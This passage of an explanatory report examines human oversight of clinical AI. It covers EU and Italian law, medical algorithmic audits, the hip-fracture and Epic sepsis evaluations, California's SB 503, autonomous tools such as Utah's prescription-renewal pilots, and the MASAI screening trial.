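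Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, entitles patients to know that AI is being used in their care. It describes AI as support for prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and leaves the decision to the medical professional in every case. It also requires periodic checks and updates of the systems. A hospital might cite this law to argue that no decision in an Italian ward can be solely automated. The SCHUFA judgment weighs against this argument, since the bank in that case had also formally made the decision to refuse the loan. Even though Italian law requires a professional to decide, evidence is still needed to show whether the professional or the AI system made a particular decision.

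These data protection rules may change too. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, and White & Case reported in July 2026 that they were still under negotiation.

### Whether a capacity to oversee is enough

The AI Act is open to the same objection as AB 1979. It only ensures that the doctor is able to oversee the system, so a manufacturer and a hospital can both comply even if the doctor accepts every wrong score for a year. Requiring evidence that oversight works, as Ben Green demands, would expose this hospital's failure, but Article 26 probably would not.

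Defenders can point out that Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". A strict notified body could ask the manufacturer to demonstrate this, for example by showing doctors 50 cases in which the score is wrong and counting how many they catch. The article does not require such a test or set a pass mark. If doctors caught only 10 of the 50, the manufacturer could still argue that it had enabled them to catch the rest.

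Technical standards could settle what "effectively" means. The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then recognises them. A manufacturer that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and is meant to turn the general wording of Articles 12 to 14 into requirements that an assessor can check. The standards are late, and the Omnibus gives their delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

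IEC 62366-1, an existing standard for medical devices, is a useful model. It requires manufacturers to test a device's interface with representative users in situations where a mistake could cause harm. A manufacturer could include wrong sepsis scores in these tests and publish the share that doctors caught. That share would measure human oversight, and publishing it would be a much better reply to the critics than training material about automation bias.

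But a product standard governs what the manufacturer does, mostly before the sale. Doctors who catch 40 out of 50 wrong scores in a quiet test room may catch far fewer at four in the morning, or after two years in which the score has nearly always been right. The Commission must write guidelines on several of the Act's duties, including Article 26, and by 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a template for manufacturers. It could use these documents to address the problem by recommending that hospitals measure how often staff catch wrong scores and that manufacturers collect the results. But the guidelines will not bind hospitals, and manufacturers will be free to ignore the template.

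## The view that systems must be tested where they are used

A manufacturer does most of its testing before it sells a system, using whatever patient records and scans it can obtain. Supporters of algorithmic audits argue that some of the worst failures appear only later, when a hospital runs the system on its own patients with its own equipment and routines. They want someone to search for those failures before staff start to rely on the system and periodically afterwards. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a detailed method for doing this. Auditors who use it look for the worst mistake a system could make, rather than the best performance it can achieve, which is what developers usually publish.

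### Why the maker's documents are not enough

A model card records what the developer knew when filling it in. Even an honest and thorough developer may have known nothing about the hospital that later bought the product.

Differences in equipment can cause a model to make errors. Liu and colleagues compared brain scans from four hospital sites and found that, before any correction, the largest differences between the scans came from the site, not the patients. If one site had supplied most of the patients with a disease, a model could learn to recognise that site's scans while appearing to recognise the disease. It would then fail at a hospital with a different scanner.

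A hospital's routines also affect how useful a model is. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on its updated sepsis model in a patient's first hour unless the result of a complete blood count, a common blood test, is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a result. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at the University of Michigan. Differences in how quickly hospitals can draw and process blood probably explain part of the gap. Epic's documentation can warn every hospital about the limitation, but it can't show how many of a particular hospital's sepsis patients will not get a reliable score in time.

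A developer could test its product at dozens of hospitals and publish the range of results. This would help buyers a lot and cost less than having each of them evaluate the product from scratch. But a buyer still wouldn't know where in that range its own hospital would fall.

### How the audit works, step by step

The method began as a way for technology companies to check their own products. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, designed an internal audit for companies to carry out before launch. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, collecting artefacts, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what. The auditors compare the product with the company's own ethical principles and can recommend cancelling it. Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented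 products, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse. They admit that the work is slow and boring, and think that AI development needs to slow down.

Liu and colleagues kept the five stages but made patient safety the main concern. They also adapted the method so that a hospital could use it even if it could not change the software. For example, an emergency department might want to use a program that looks for hip fractures on x-rays.

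In the scoping stage, the auditors write down the program's intended use and intended impact. The developer defines the use, for example detecting fractures near the top of the thigh bone so that patients who have them go straight to the orthopaedic team. The hospital checks that its own plans match this use, and is better placed than the developer to define the impact, such as faster surgery or fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also list any outcome so serious that it must never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb.

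Next they map the system and the clinical task. They trace the image from the x-ray machine to the program, and the result from the program to a doctor, noting who acts on it and what would catch a mistake. At each step they ask what could go wrong.

They then collect artefacts such as the model card, earlier test results, descriptions of the data and, if possible, access to the model. Hospitals rarely see a developer's code, but Liu and colleagues think hospitals can learn nearly as much by submitting new cases and recording the answers. They also consider the complete training data a low priority, since a model can make almost no errors on the cases it learned from and still do badly on new ones. The truth about each case is harder to obtain. If a patient goes home after a normal x-ray and later has a scan at another hospital, the first hospital may never learn that it missed a fracture.

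After testing, the auditors decide how to respond to the results. The developer can retrain the model, move its alarm threshold or narrow its intended use. The hospital can add human checks, keep the program away from certain patients, change how staff take the images or stop using it. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on a minimum level of performance below which the hospital switches the system off at once, so that nobody has to argue about it during a crisis. They also want hospitals to report errors that staff caught in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard. Finally, the auditors write a report and set a date for the next audit.

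Deciding whether an error rate is acceptable also requires knowing how often doctors make errors on the same task. Most hospitals don't measure this. Liu and colleagues mention the UK's screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease as exceptions.

### Scoring the possible failures

During mapping, the auditors use failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method common in aerospace and medical devices. They list the ways a product could fail and score each one for severity, likely frequency, and how hard it would be to detect before it did harm. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number, which they use to decide what to investigate first.

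The scores below are invented examples for a hip-fracture program in an emergency department. Each runs from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 means the failure could injure or kill a patient, an occurrence of 4 means it happens several times a day, and a detection score of 4 means staff would almost certainly not notice it in time.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
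| The alarm threshold is wrong for this hospital, so the program misses many fractures | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| The program sees a fracture in a hip deformed by disease | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| The program misses an obvious fracture | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The program gives no result because the hip contains a metal implant | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

These auditors would look at the threshold first. Liu and colleagues warn against treating any total score as a pass mark, because the scores are subjective and useful only for ranking risks.

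The third row scores 1 for detection because it assumes that a doctor looks at every x-ray and would see an obvious fracture. If doctors have stopped looking at the x-rays that the program labels normal, the detection score should be 4, which raises the total from 4 to 16. In the real hip-fracture audit that Liu and colleagues use as their example, the auditors left detection out. They thought that staff could not easily detect most of the failures in the existing workflow, so nearly every failure would have received the same score.

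### Three kinds of test

In exploratory error analysis, an auditor examines every known error and looks for something the cases have in common. For example, a program that detects skin cancer may have learned to treat the ink that surgeons use to mark suspicious moles as a sign of cancer. An auditor might notice ink on most of the harmless moles that the program called cancer. Liu and colleagues would also count a correct answer as an error if the program based it on the ink, because a program that relies on ink will miss cancers without it and misclassify harmless moles that have it.

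Subgroup testing measures performance separately for different kinds of patient or image. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting a collapsed lung on chest x-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 on x-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on those that did not. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to find patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, and it was less able to find the untreated patients who needed it most.

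Auditors can also compare a system's results across places. Liu and colleagues also cite tests of a program for diabetic eye disease. In one Singapore survey, it gave false alarms for about 27% of eyes that needed no referral, compared with about 8% at an eye hospital. But results for small groups are easy to overinterpret. An auditor who checks 20 subgroups will probably find one that looks bad by chance, so Liu and colleagues recommend confirming any suspicion in a larger sample.

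In adversarial testing, the auditor changes the input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Researchers did this with a program designed to detect COVID-19 on chest x-rays, and found that the position of the patient's shoulders and the letters marking left and right could mislead it. The method should also work for language models. An auditor could submit a patient's notes twice, changing only the stated race, and compare the treatment plans. She would have to repeat the comparison many times, since a language model can give different answers to identical notes.

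### A hip-fracture detector that beat the radiologists

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a hip-fracture detector that some of them had built and trained on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They first compared it with five radiologists on 400 other images from the hospital's emergency patients, half of which showed a fracture. The detector's AUC was 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists. It found 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm, which was better than any of the radiologists did.

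They then tested it on 81 images from Stanford University in California. The AUC was still 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Adelaide the detector found only 30 of the 40 fractures. It still scored broken hips higher than healthy ones, but many of those scores fell below the threshold. To find more than 95% of the Stanford fractures, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which produced false alarms for about 12% of the healthy hips. Because the sample included only 40 fractures, the true detection rate at the original threshold could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, but even 86% is well below the 95.5% measured in Adelaide. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the detector would be unusable at Stanford without a new threshold. A hospital could not have seen this problem from a model card that reported only the AUC.

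The audit found other problems in the Adelaide results. A radiologist reviewed all ten errors and noticed several hips with abnormal bones. The team then searched the 400 images for similar cases and found six with severe deformities or Paget's disease, which distorts bone. The detector was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. The researchers acknowledged that six cases prove very little, but they now knew what to look for in a larger sample.

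The detector also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would easily see. Someone had to look at the individual errors to find this miss, because subgroup testing showed a perfect AUC of 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. The detector presumably scored the missed fracture higher than every healthy hip but still below the alarm threshold.

The researchers planned a randomised trial as their next step. The audit proposed excluding deformed hips from the system's intended use if further monitoring confirmed the problem. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), the college of radiologists for Australia and New Zealand was adding audits to its practice standards.

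### Epic's first sepsis model and its replacement

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers outside the company later tested it on their own hospitals' patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUCs in these studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

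Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor often orders antibiotics because she already suspects an infection. If her order raises the patient's score, the resulting alarm gives her no new information, and a test that counts such alarms as successes makes the model look much more useful than it is.

In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed some of these criticisms. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trains this version on local data, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues could compare the two versions fairly because the old one kept calculating scores in the background after the four health systems switched to the new one.

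| Measure, across four health systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site. Unlike the old version, it did nearly as well when the researchers counted only the time before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics or a culture. But staff using the new version would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

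Outside testing exposed a serious weakness, and Epic's next model was considerably better, though the company may have had other reasons for the redesign. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### A tool that predicted cost instead of need

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of racial bias in a tool from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Healthcare providers across the United States used the tool to decide which patients to offer care management, which is extra help for people with complex illnesses. The study found that the tool gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally at risk, according to a summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 503* (2025). The tool predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than the patient's need for it, and the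 health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions.

An accurate model can still lead a hospital to treat equally ill patients unequally, as an invented example shows. Two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. The white patient's care will cost $12,000 next year, and the Black patient's will cost $8,000 because he has more difficulty seeing specialists. The model predicts both figures exactly, and the hospital offers help to everyone above $10,000, so only the white patient gets it. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would find no error. To find the problem, she would have to compare the predictions with how ill the patients were.

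The scoping stage, before any testing, is the right time to ask whether cost is a good measure of need. This case also supports local testing less strongly than the hip-fracture audit does, because the fault was in what the developer chose to predict. That fault could have affected patients at every hospital that used the tool, and the developer could have found it without visiting any of them. The case does support testing by someone who doesn't accept the developer's definition of success.

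The finding later became part of the argument for SB 503, California's law on bias in clinical decision support. The fact sheet *SB 503*, from the office of Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, the bill's author, cites the study.

### Who should carry out the audit

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can see the training data and change the model | Has an interest in a good result |
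| Hospital | Knows its patients and routines, and can change how staff use the system | Often lacks the skills, and cannot change the model |
| Outside body | Does not depend on the product's success | Often sees only the model's outputs |

Raji and colleagues favour internal auditors because companies usually withhold training data and development records from outsiders, and outside audits tend to happen after a product has harmed people. They concede that employees share their employer's interests and an internal audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. The hip-fracture researchers examined their own detector and published its failures, but they had no company funding and no product to sell.

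Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to do the audit together, but admit that nobody has settled who should be responsible. Auditing requires both clinical and computing skills, which medical schools don't teach together. The Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists has recommended that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to audit its AI systems regularly, though few radiologists have the training. Joint audits would also do little for poorer and independent US hospitals, which test their models less often than others.

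### What California's SB 503 requires

According to Holland & Knight, SB 503 takes effect on 1 January 2027, four days after the federal requirement for source attributes ends. The law, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), requires developers and deployers to make reasonable efforts to identify clinical decision support systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of "biased impacts". These are harms to a person's access to care, quality of care or health outcomes because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. For each system they identify:

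- the developer must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk
- the developer must give the hospital a statement of the system's intended uses and known risks, with a summary of its training data, its test results and how to monitor it
- the hospital must monitor the system regularly and take reasonable and proportionate steps against bias

The hospital is entitled to the documents at the first sale, or earlier if it asks, and again after any material update. Even a small California hospital will therefore get some of the information that hospitals elsewhere may have to negotiate for.

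The monitoring duty comes closest to an audit in the place of use, but the law does not define "regularly" or specify what the hospital should measure. It sets no penalty of its own and names no agency to enforce it. The duty also covers only bias. If a hospital installed the hip-fracture detector with the wrong threshold and the detector missed a quarter of all fractures, SB 503 would not require the hospital to act as long as the detector missed them equally often in every protected group. The protected characteristics come from a state civil rights law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not include age in its list of them, although Holland & Knight gives it as an example.

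SB 503 goes further than federal rules in some respects. Since 2024, federal regulations have prohibited hospitals and insurers that receive federal health funding from discriminating through decision support tools. These hospitals and insurers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs. A model that predicts cost can be biased without using any of these inputs, so a hospital looking for such tools could overlook it. SB 503 covers the risk of a biased result, whatever the inputs, and also applies to developers.

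However, the final version is narrower than earlier ones. In July 2025 the bill covered systems that help allocate healthcare resources as well as those that support clinical decisions, but the enacted definition mentions only diagnosis, treatment and the timing of care. Lawyers could argue about whether choosing patients for extra help counts as treatment, so the law may not clearly cover the kind of tool its supporters cited as evidence.

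Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits. The July 2025 amendments would have required developers to submit their systems to an independent auditor every year from 2030 and publish a summary of the results. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought many users could not judge whether a developer was complying, and it hoped the delay until 2030 would give a market for auditors time to develop. Even without the requirement, the bill had opponents, including ATA Action (2026), a telehealth advocacy group that asked Newsom to veto it. The audits would have been valuable but would not have covered hospitals that only deploy a system. An auditor who visited only Epic, for example, would not have discovered how many sepsis patients in Michigan had no blood count in their first hour.

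### When clinicians sign without reading

Liu and colleagues list extra human oversight as one of the hospital's remedies when an audit finds errors, but the hip-fracture study could not show whether doctors would catch the detector's mistakes, because the radiologists and the detector read the x-rays independently. Nobody tested how a doctor responds when the detector misses a visible fracture. If she accepts the result without opening the image, the patient goes home with a broken hip, but the detector's measured accuracy is the same as if she had caught the error.

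Unthinking agreement can improve a model's measured results. In the sepsis study, a patient with failing organs counted as a sepsis case only if clinicians had also taken a culture and given antibiotics. If a doctor orders both because of an alarm, a false alarm can count as a correct prediction. And if a patient with sepsis gets a low score and nobody treats her for it, the study does not count her as a missed case. Wong and colleagues recognised the first problem and checked whether recorded sepsis had become more common after the new model arrived. It had not, so the effect was probably small at those four health systems, though it could be large at a hospital where doctors acted on every alarm.

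Hospitals that use the audit method are supposed to consider automation bias when they map how staff will use a system. But all three kinds of test examine the software's answers, so a hospital could complete all of them without learning whether its doctors had read those answers before signing.

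## The view that some clinical tasks should be handed over to machines

If a hospital finds that its doctors are signing without reading, it can try to make them read or consider whether it needs their signatures at all. Some researchers and companies would openly let software decide the cases it handles well, instead of keeping a human who appears to check each one. Few doctors agree. In a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, no respondent said that AI should manage even routine decisions without a doctor's oversight, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

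### Why a compulsory check can do harm

The case for autonomy is clearest where clinicians are scarce. Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 diabetic patients, 100 of whom have serious retinal disease. If half of those 100 see an eye specialist who never makes a mistake, the specialist finds 50 cases. A program that catches only 87% of cases but tests every patient finds 87. Requiring a specialist to confirm every result would bring back the shortage the program was meant to relieve.

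Even where clinicians are available, a compulsory check takes time. A radiologist who spends one minute on each of 300 normal x-rays has five hours less for the difficult ones. And if the program is more accurate than she is, her corrections may add more errors than they remove.

Both arguments depend on measurements showing that the program performs as well as claimed in these patients and that its mistakes are no more dangerous than the ones it prevents.

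### Rajpurkar and Topol's division of labour

The best-known advocates of dividing the work between doctors and AI are Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol. In a *New York Times* essay of February 2025, excerpted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they questioned the common assumption that a doctor with AI must do better than either alone. They cited growing evidence that AI alone outperforms doctors, even when the doctors use it as a tool.

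Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists who read an image alongside AI are prone both to automation bias and to its opposite, dismissing the AI's correct findings, which he calls automation neglect. He would therefore give the radiologist and the software different parts of the workflow, or different cases, instead of having both do the same task.

Rajpurkar and Topol developed this proposal, which they call role separation, in a 2025 journal editorial. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one version, in which a department sorts scans by complexity and clarity. Software handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

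The sorting is itself a clinical judgement, however. If software wrongly classes a scan as simple, no radiologist will look at it. Role separation removes the bias that comes from reading together, but it makes the accuracy of the sorting much more important.

Rajpurkar and Topol don't claim that general medical AI can already take over. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar suggests that independent bodies certify such systems and says, "We're not there yet." He expects the turning point to come when a system can competently handle the range of tasks that a senior trainee doctor does. Several narrower systems already work without a clinician reading each case.

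### Eye screening without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease in primary care. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes. The program then reports that the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist, that the patient tested negative and should return in a year, or that the photographs are too poor to judge.

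Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and colleagues tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of an expert reading centre, which had better photographs and additional scans. The program identified 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Both figures exceeded the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

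The company has said it accepts liability for the program's errors when clinics use it as directed, and AMA policy holds that developers of autonomous systems should accept such liability. The clinic is still responsible for taking proper photographs and making sure referred patients are seen. Monitoring is weaker because, although the maker must report serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, no specialist examines the patients with negative results, so a missed case may not come to light for years. A clinic could check for missed cases by sending a small random sample of these patients to a specialist.

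In July 2026 the US Medicare program proposed a separate payment category for clinical software, including programs for retinal screening. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) warns that paying for each use could increase testing without a clear benefit, since an extra use costs the software company almost nothing.

### Normal chest x-rays reported by software

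ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European certification in 2022 to report some chest x-rays by itself. It reports only the x-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and sends the rest to a radiologist.

In 2023 Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark published a test of the program on x-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. Specialist chest radiologists judged 1,100 x-rays abnormal and 429 normal. The program held back 1,090 (99.1%) of the abnormal ones for a radiologist. The original hospital reports had recognised only about 72% as abnormal, although radiologists may leave out minor or long-standing findings that they consider unimportant.

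That caution limits the benefit, because the program cleared only 120 of the 429 normal x-rays, 8% of the total workload. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, so about one in 13 of the x-rays that no radiologist would have read were abnormal. The proportion would be much lower in a clinic where most patients are healthy. A hospital therefore needs to know the error rate among the x-rays that the program clears, as well as the 99.1% figure.

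Oxipit usually runs its program on a hospital's old x-rays, then has radiologists check the program's reports for a time, and only then lets it report alone. European law has no special liability rule for autonomous reporting. The maker is liable for a defective product and the hospital for the care it gives. A revised EU directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that regulators and insurers remain reluctant to approve or fully cover autonomous radiology.

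### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah has gone further and let a chatbot from the company Doctronic authorise prescriptions, a task the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspends enforcement of certain licensing rules for 12 months, with one possible extension. Despite the word "draft" in its title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

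A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The chatbot checks a national prescription database and asks whether the drug is working, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes and whether her health has changed. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may renew only drugs on a list of about 190, and it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must call in a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

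Doctronic supported its application with its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. This is weak evidence for renewals, because an urgent-care visit usually concerns a new problem, while a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient. The state therefore planned to reduce human review in stages. It has since approved a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes creams and gels for acne, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes.

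| Doctors' review | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Doctronic's 250 patients, spread over 190 drugs, average little more than one per drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much better test, but the 250 in the agreement refers to patients.

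In early July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to fully automate renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results from the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 720 and referred 280 to a doctor. The doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They thought about 87 of the 280 referrals were unnecessary.

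According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the disagreements generally involved mild risks. So 91% agreement may be about what a second doctor would achieve. But the reviewers worked from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a question it hadn't asked. They were also judging a recommendation already made, which can lead to automation bias. The state has begun an independent evaluation. Having some reviewers interview the patient themselves, without seeing the recommendation, would be a much stronger test.

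The state's medical board learned of the agreement only after the program was live. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a fair answer for the first stage, but the pilot's purpose is to move to the later stages.

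Utah made a better argument in May, when its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) pointed out that ordinary renewals often get little attention too. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records. Patients are also harmed when they go without their medicine, and the memorandum cites an estimate that around 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking prescribed drugs.

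This argument rightly compares the AI with real doctors instead of ideal ones. But the state concedes that it has little precise data on how carefully doctors review renewals, and that a patient's full record matters most in long-term illness. The state also relies on the drug list to keep the risk low, saying that it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same memorandum, the state recommends requiring current laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners on that list, and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also recommends removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. The medical board's members were right to worry about at least some of these drugs.

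### The MASAI trial removed one reading and kept another

Breast screening has produced much stronger evidence, from a randomised trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues assigned nearly 106,000 women either to that routine or to a procedure that began with software. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

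| Result | With the software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. Some tumours would never have harmed the patient, so finding more of them does not prove that screening has improved. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The results, published in January 2026, showed a 12% lower rate with the software. That difference could be due to chance, as the true effect could lie anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, but the trial met its goal of showing that the new procedure was no more than 20%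 worse.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial is good evidence for dropping the second reading of most mammograms but no evidence about dropping both readings. The remaining radiologist may have caught many of the software's mistakes or hardly any. We would need a trial comparing one reading with none to know.

### Auditing a system that nobody checks case by case

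If a program decides alone, an audit needs to establish what happened to the patients, rather than whether a doctor thought before signing. For renewals, auditors would count harmful drug reactions, hospital admissions and interruptions in treatment, and compare them with those of similar patients who went to a doctor. Utah doesn't yet have such results. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had scheduled most outcome measures for later stages.

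The program also needs declared limits and a rule for what happens if it fails. Holland & Knight report that Nolla must reach 95% agreement with its reviewing doctors before it moves to lighter review, and must not miss any case that it should have stopped or passed to a doctor at once. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company can propose its own benchmarks, but the state must approve and publish them. Doctronic's 91% would have fallen short of Nolla's threshold, though requests for more information account for the whole gap and may not all have been serious disagreements.

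Honest labelling means telling patients, pharmacists and courts that a machine made the decision. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and must mark its renewals for pharmacists. Yet its agreement also protects a clinician from professional discipline if their only part in a renewal is to be "the named prescriber". Nolla's prescriptions also carry a clinician's name, although its chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that no person writes them. Their record does identify them as the AI's work. A name may help a pharmacist who needs somebody to call, but it should be labelled as a contact or supervisor so that the prescription does not suggest that the clinician made the decision.

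### Accountability, rare cases and consent

Critics ask who answers for a mistake when there is no doctor to discipline or sue. Supporters reply that an autonomous system can make responsibility clearer, because the company can't blame a clinician for failing to catch the error. LumineticsCore's maker accepted that responsibility. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service excluded liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 and six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state has since reported changes to the terms to clarify liability. The agreement itself leaves injured patients free to sue. In her commentary on the contract, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford,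 still found Doctronic's accountability unclear. A state could settle the matter by requiring companies to accept full liability and carry adequate insurance before their systems work without a doctor.

Rare serious errors are harder to rule out. If doctors review 250 patients and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, it could still be about 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Doctors make rare errors too, and nobody reviews their first 1,250 renewals. But a fault in a program can affect everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Referring unusual cases to a human helps only if the program can detect them.

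The final stage of review would catch few of these errors. If the five-month pattern continued, doctors checking 5–10% of renewals would see three to seven of the 65 doubtful ones in every 1,000 requests. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. A state that wants to keep the program could concentrate the checks on riskier drugs instead of sampling at random. August AI's newer renewal pilot ranks drugs by risk and starts with the safer ones, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

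Doctronic's patients must agree to take part and can ask for a doctor at any point. But consent means less when a patient has no alternative, and the state cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Supporters can fairly say that banning the program would leave these patients with even less choice. Still, a doctor has to be a realistic option for those who want one. Doctronic's ordinary video visits cost $39, nearly ten times as much as a renewal, and a patient who had to pay the difference might accept the AI's decision because she couldn't afford to ask a doctor about it.

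## Whether clinicians reject wrong advice, and what helps them

Requiring disclosure or reserving the decision for a clinician protects a patient only if the clinician notices bad advice and rejects it. Researchers have tested this on hospital doctors, radiologists, pathologists and nurses, mostly by planting errors in the advice. In most of these experiments, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate, and the remedies that regulators rely on most did little to prevent this.

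### Trained doctors and planted errors

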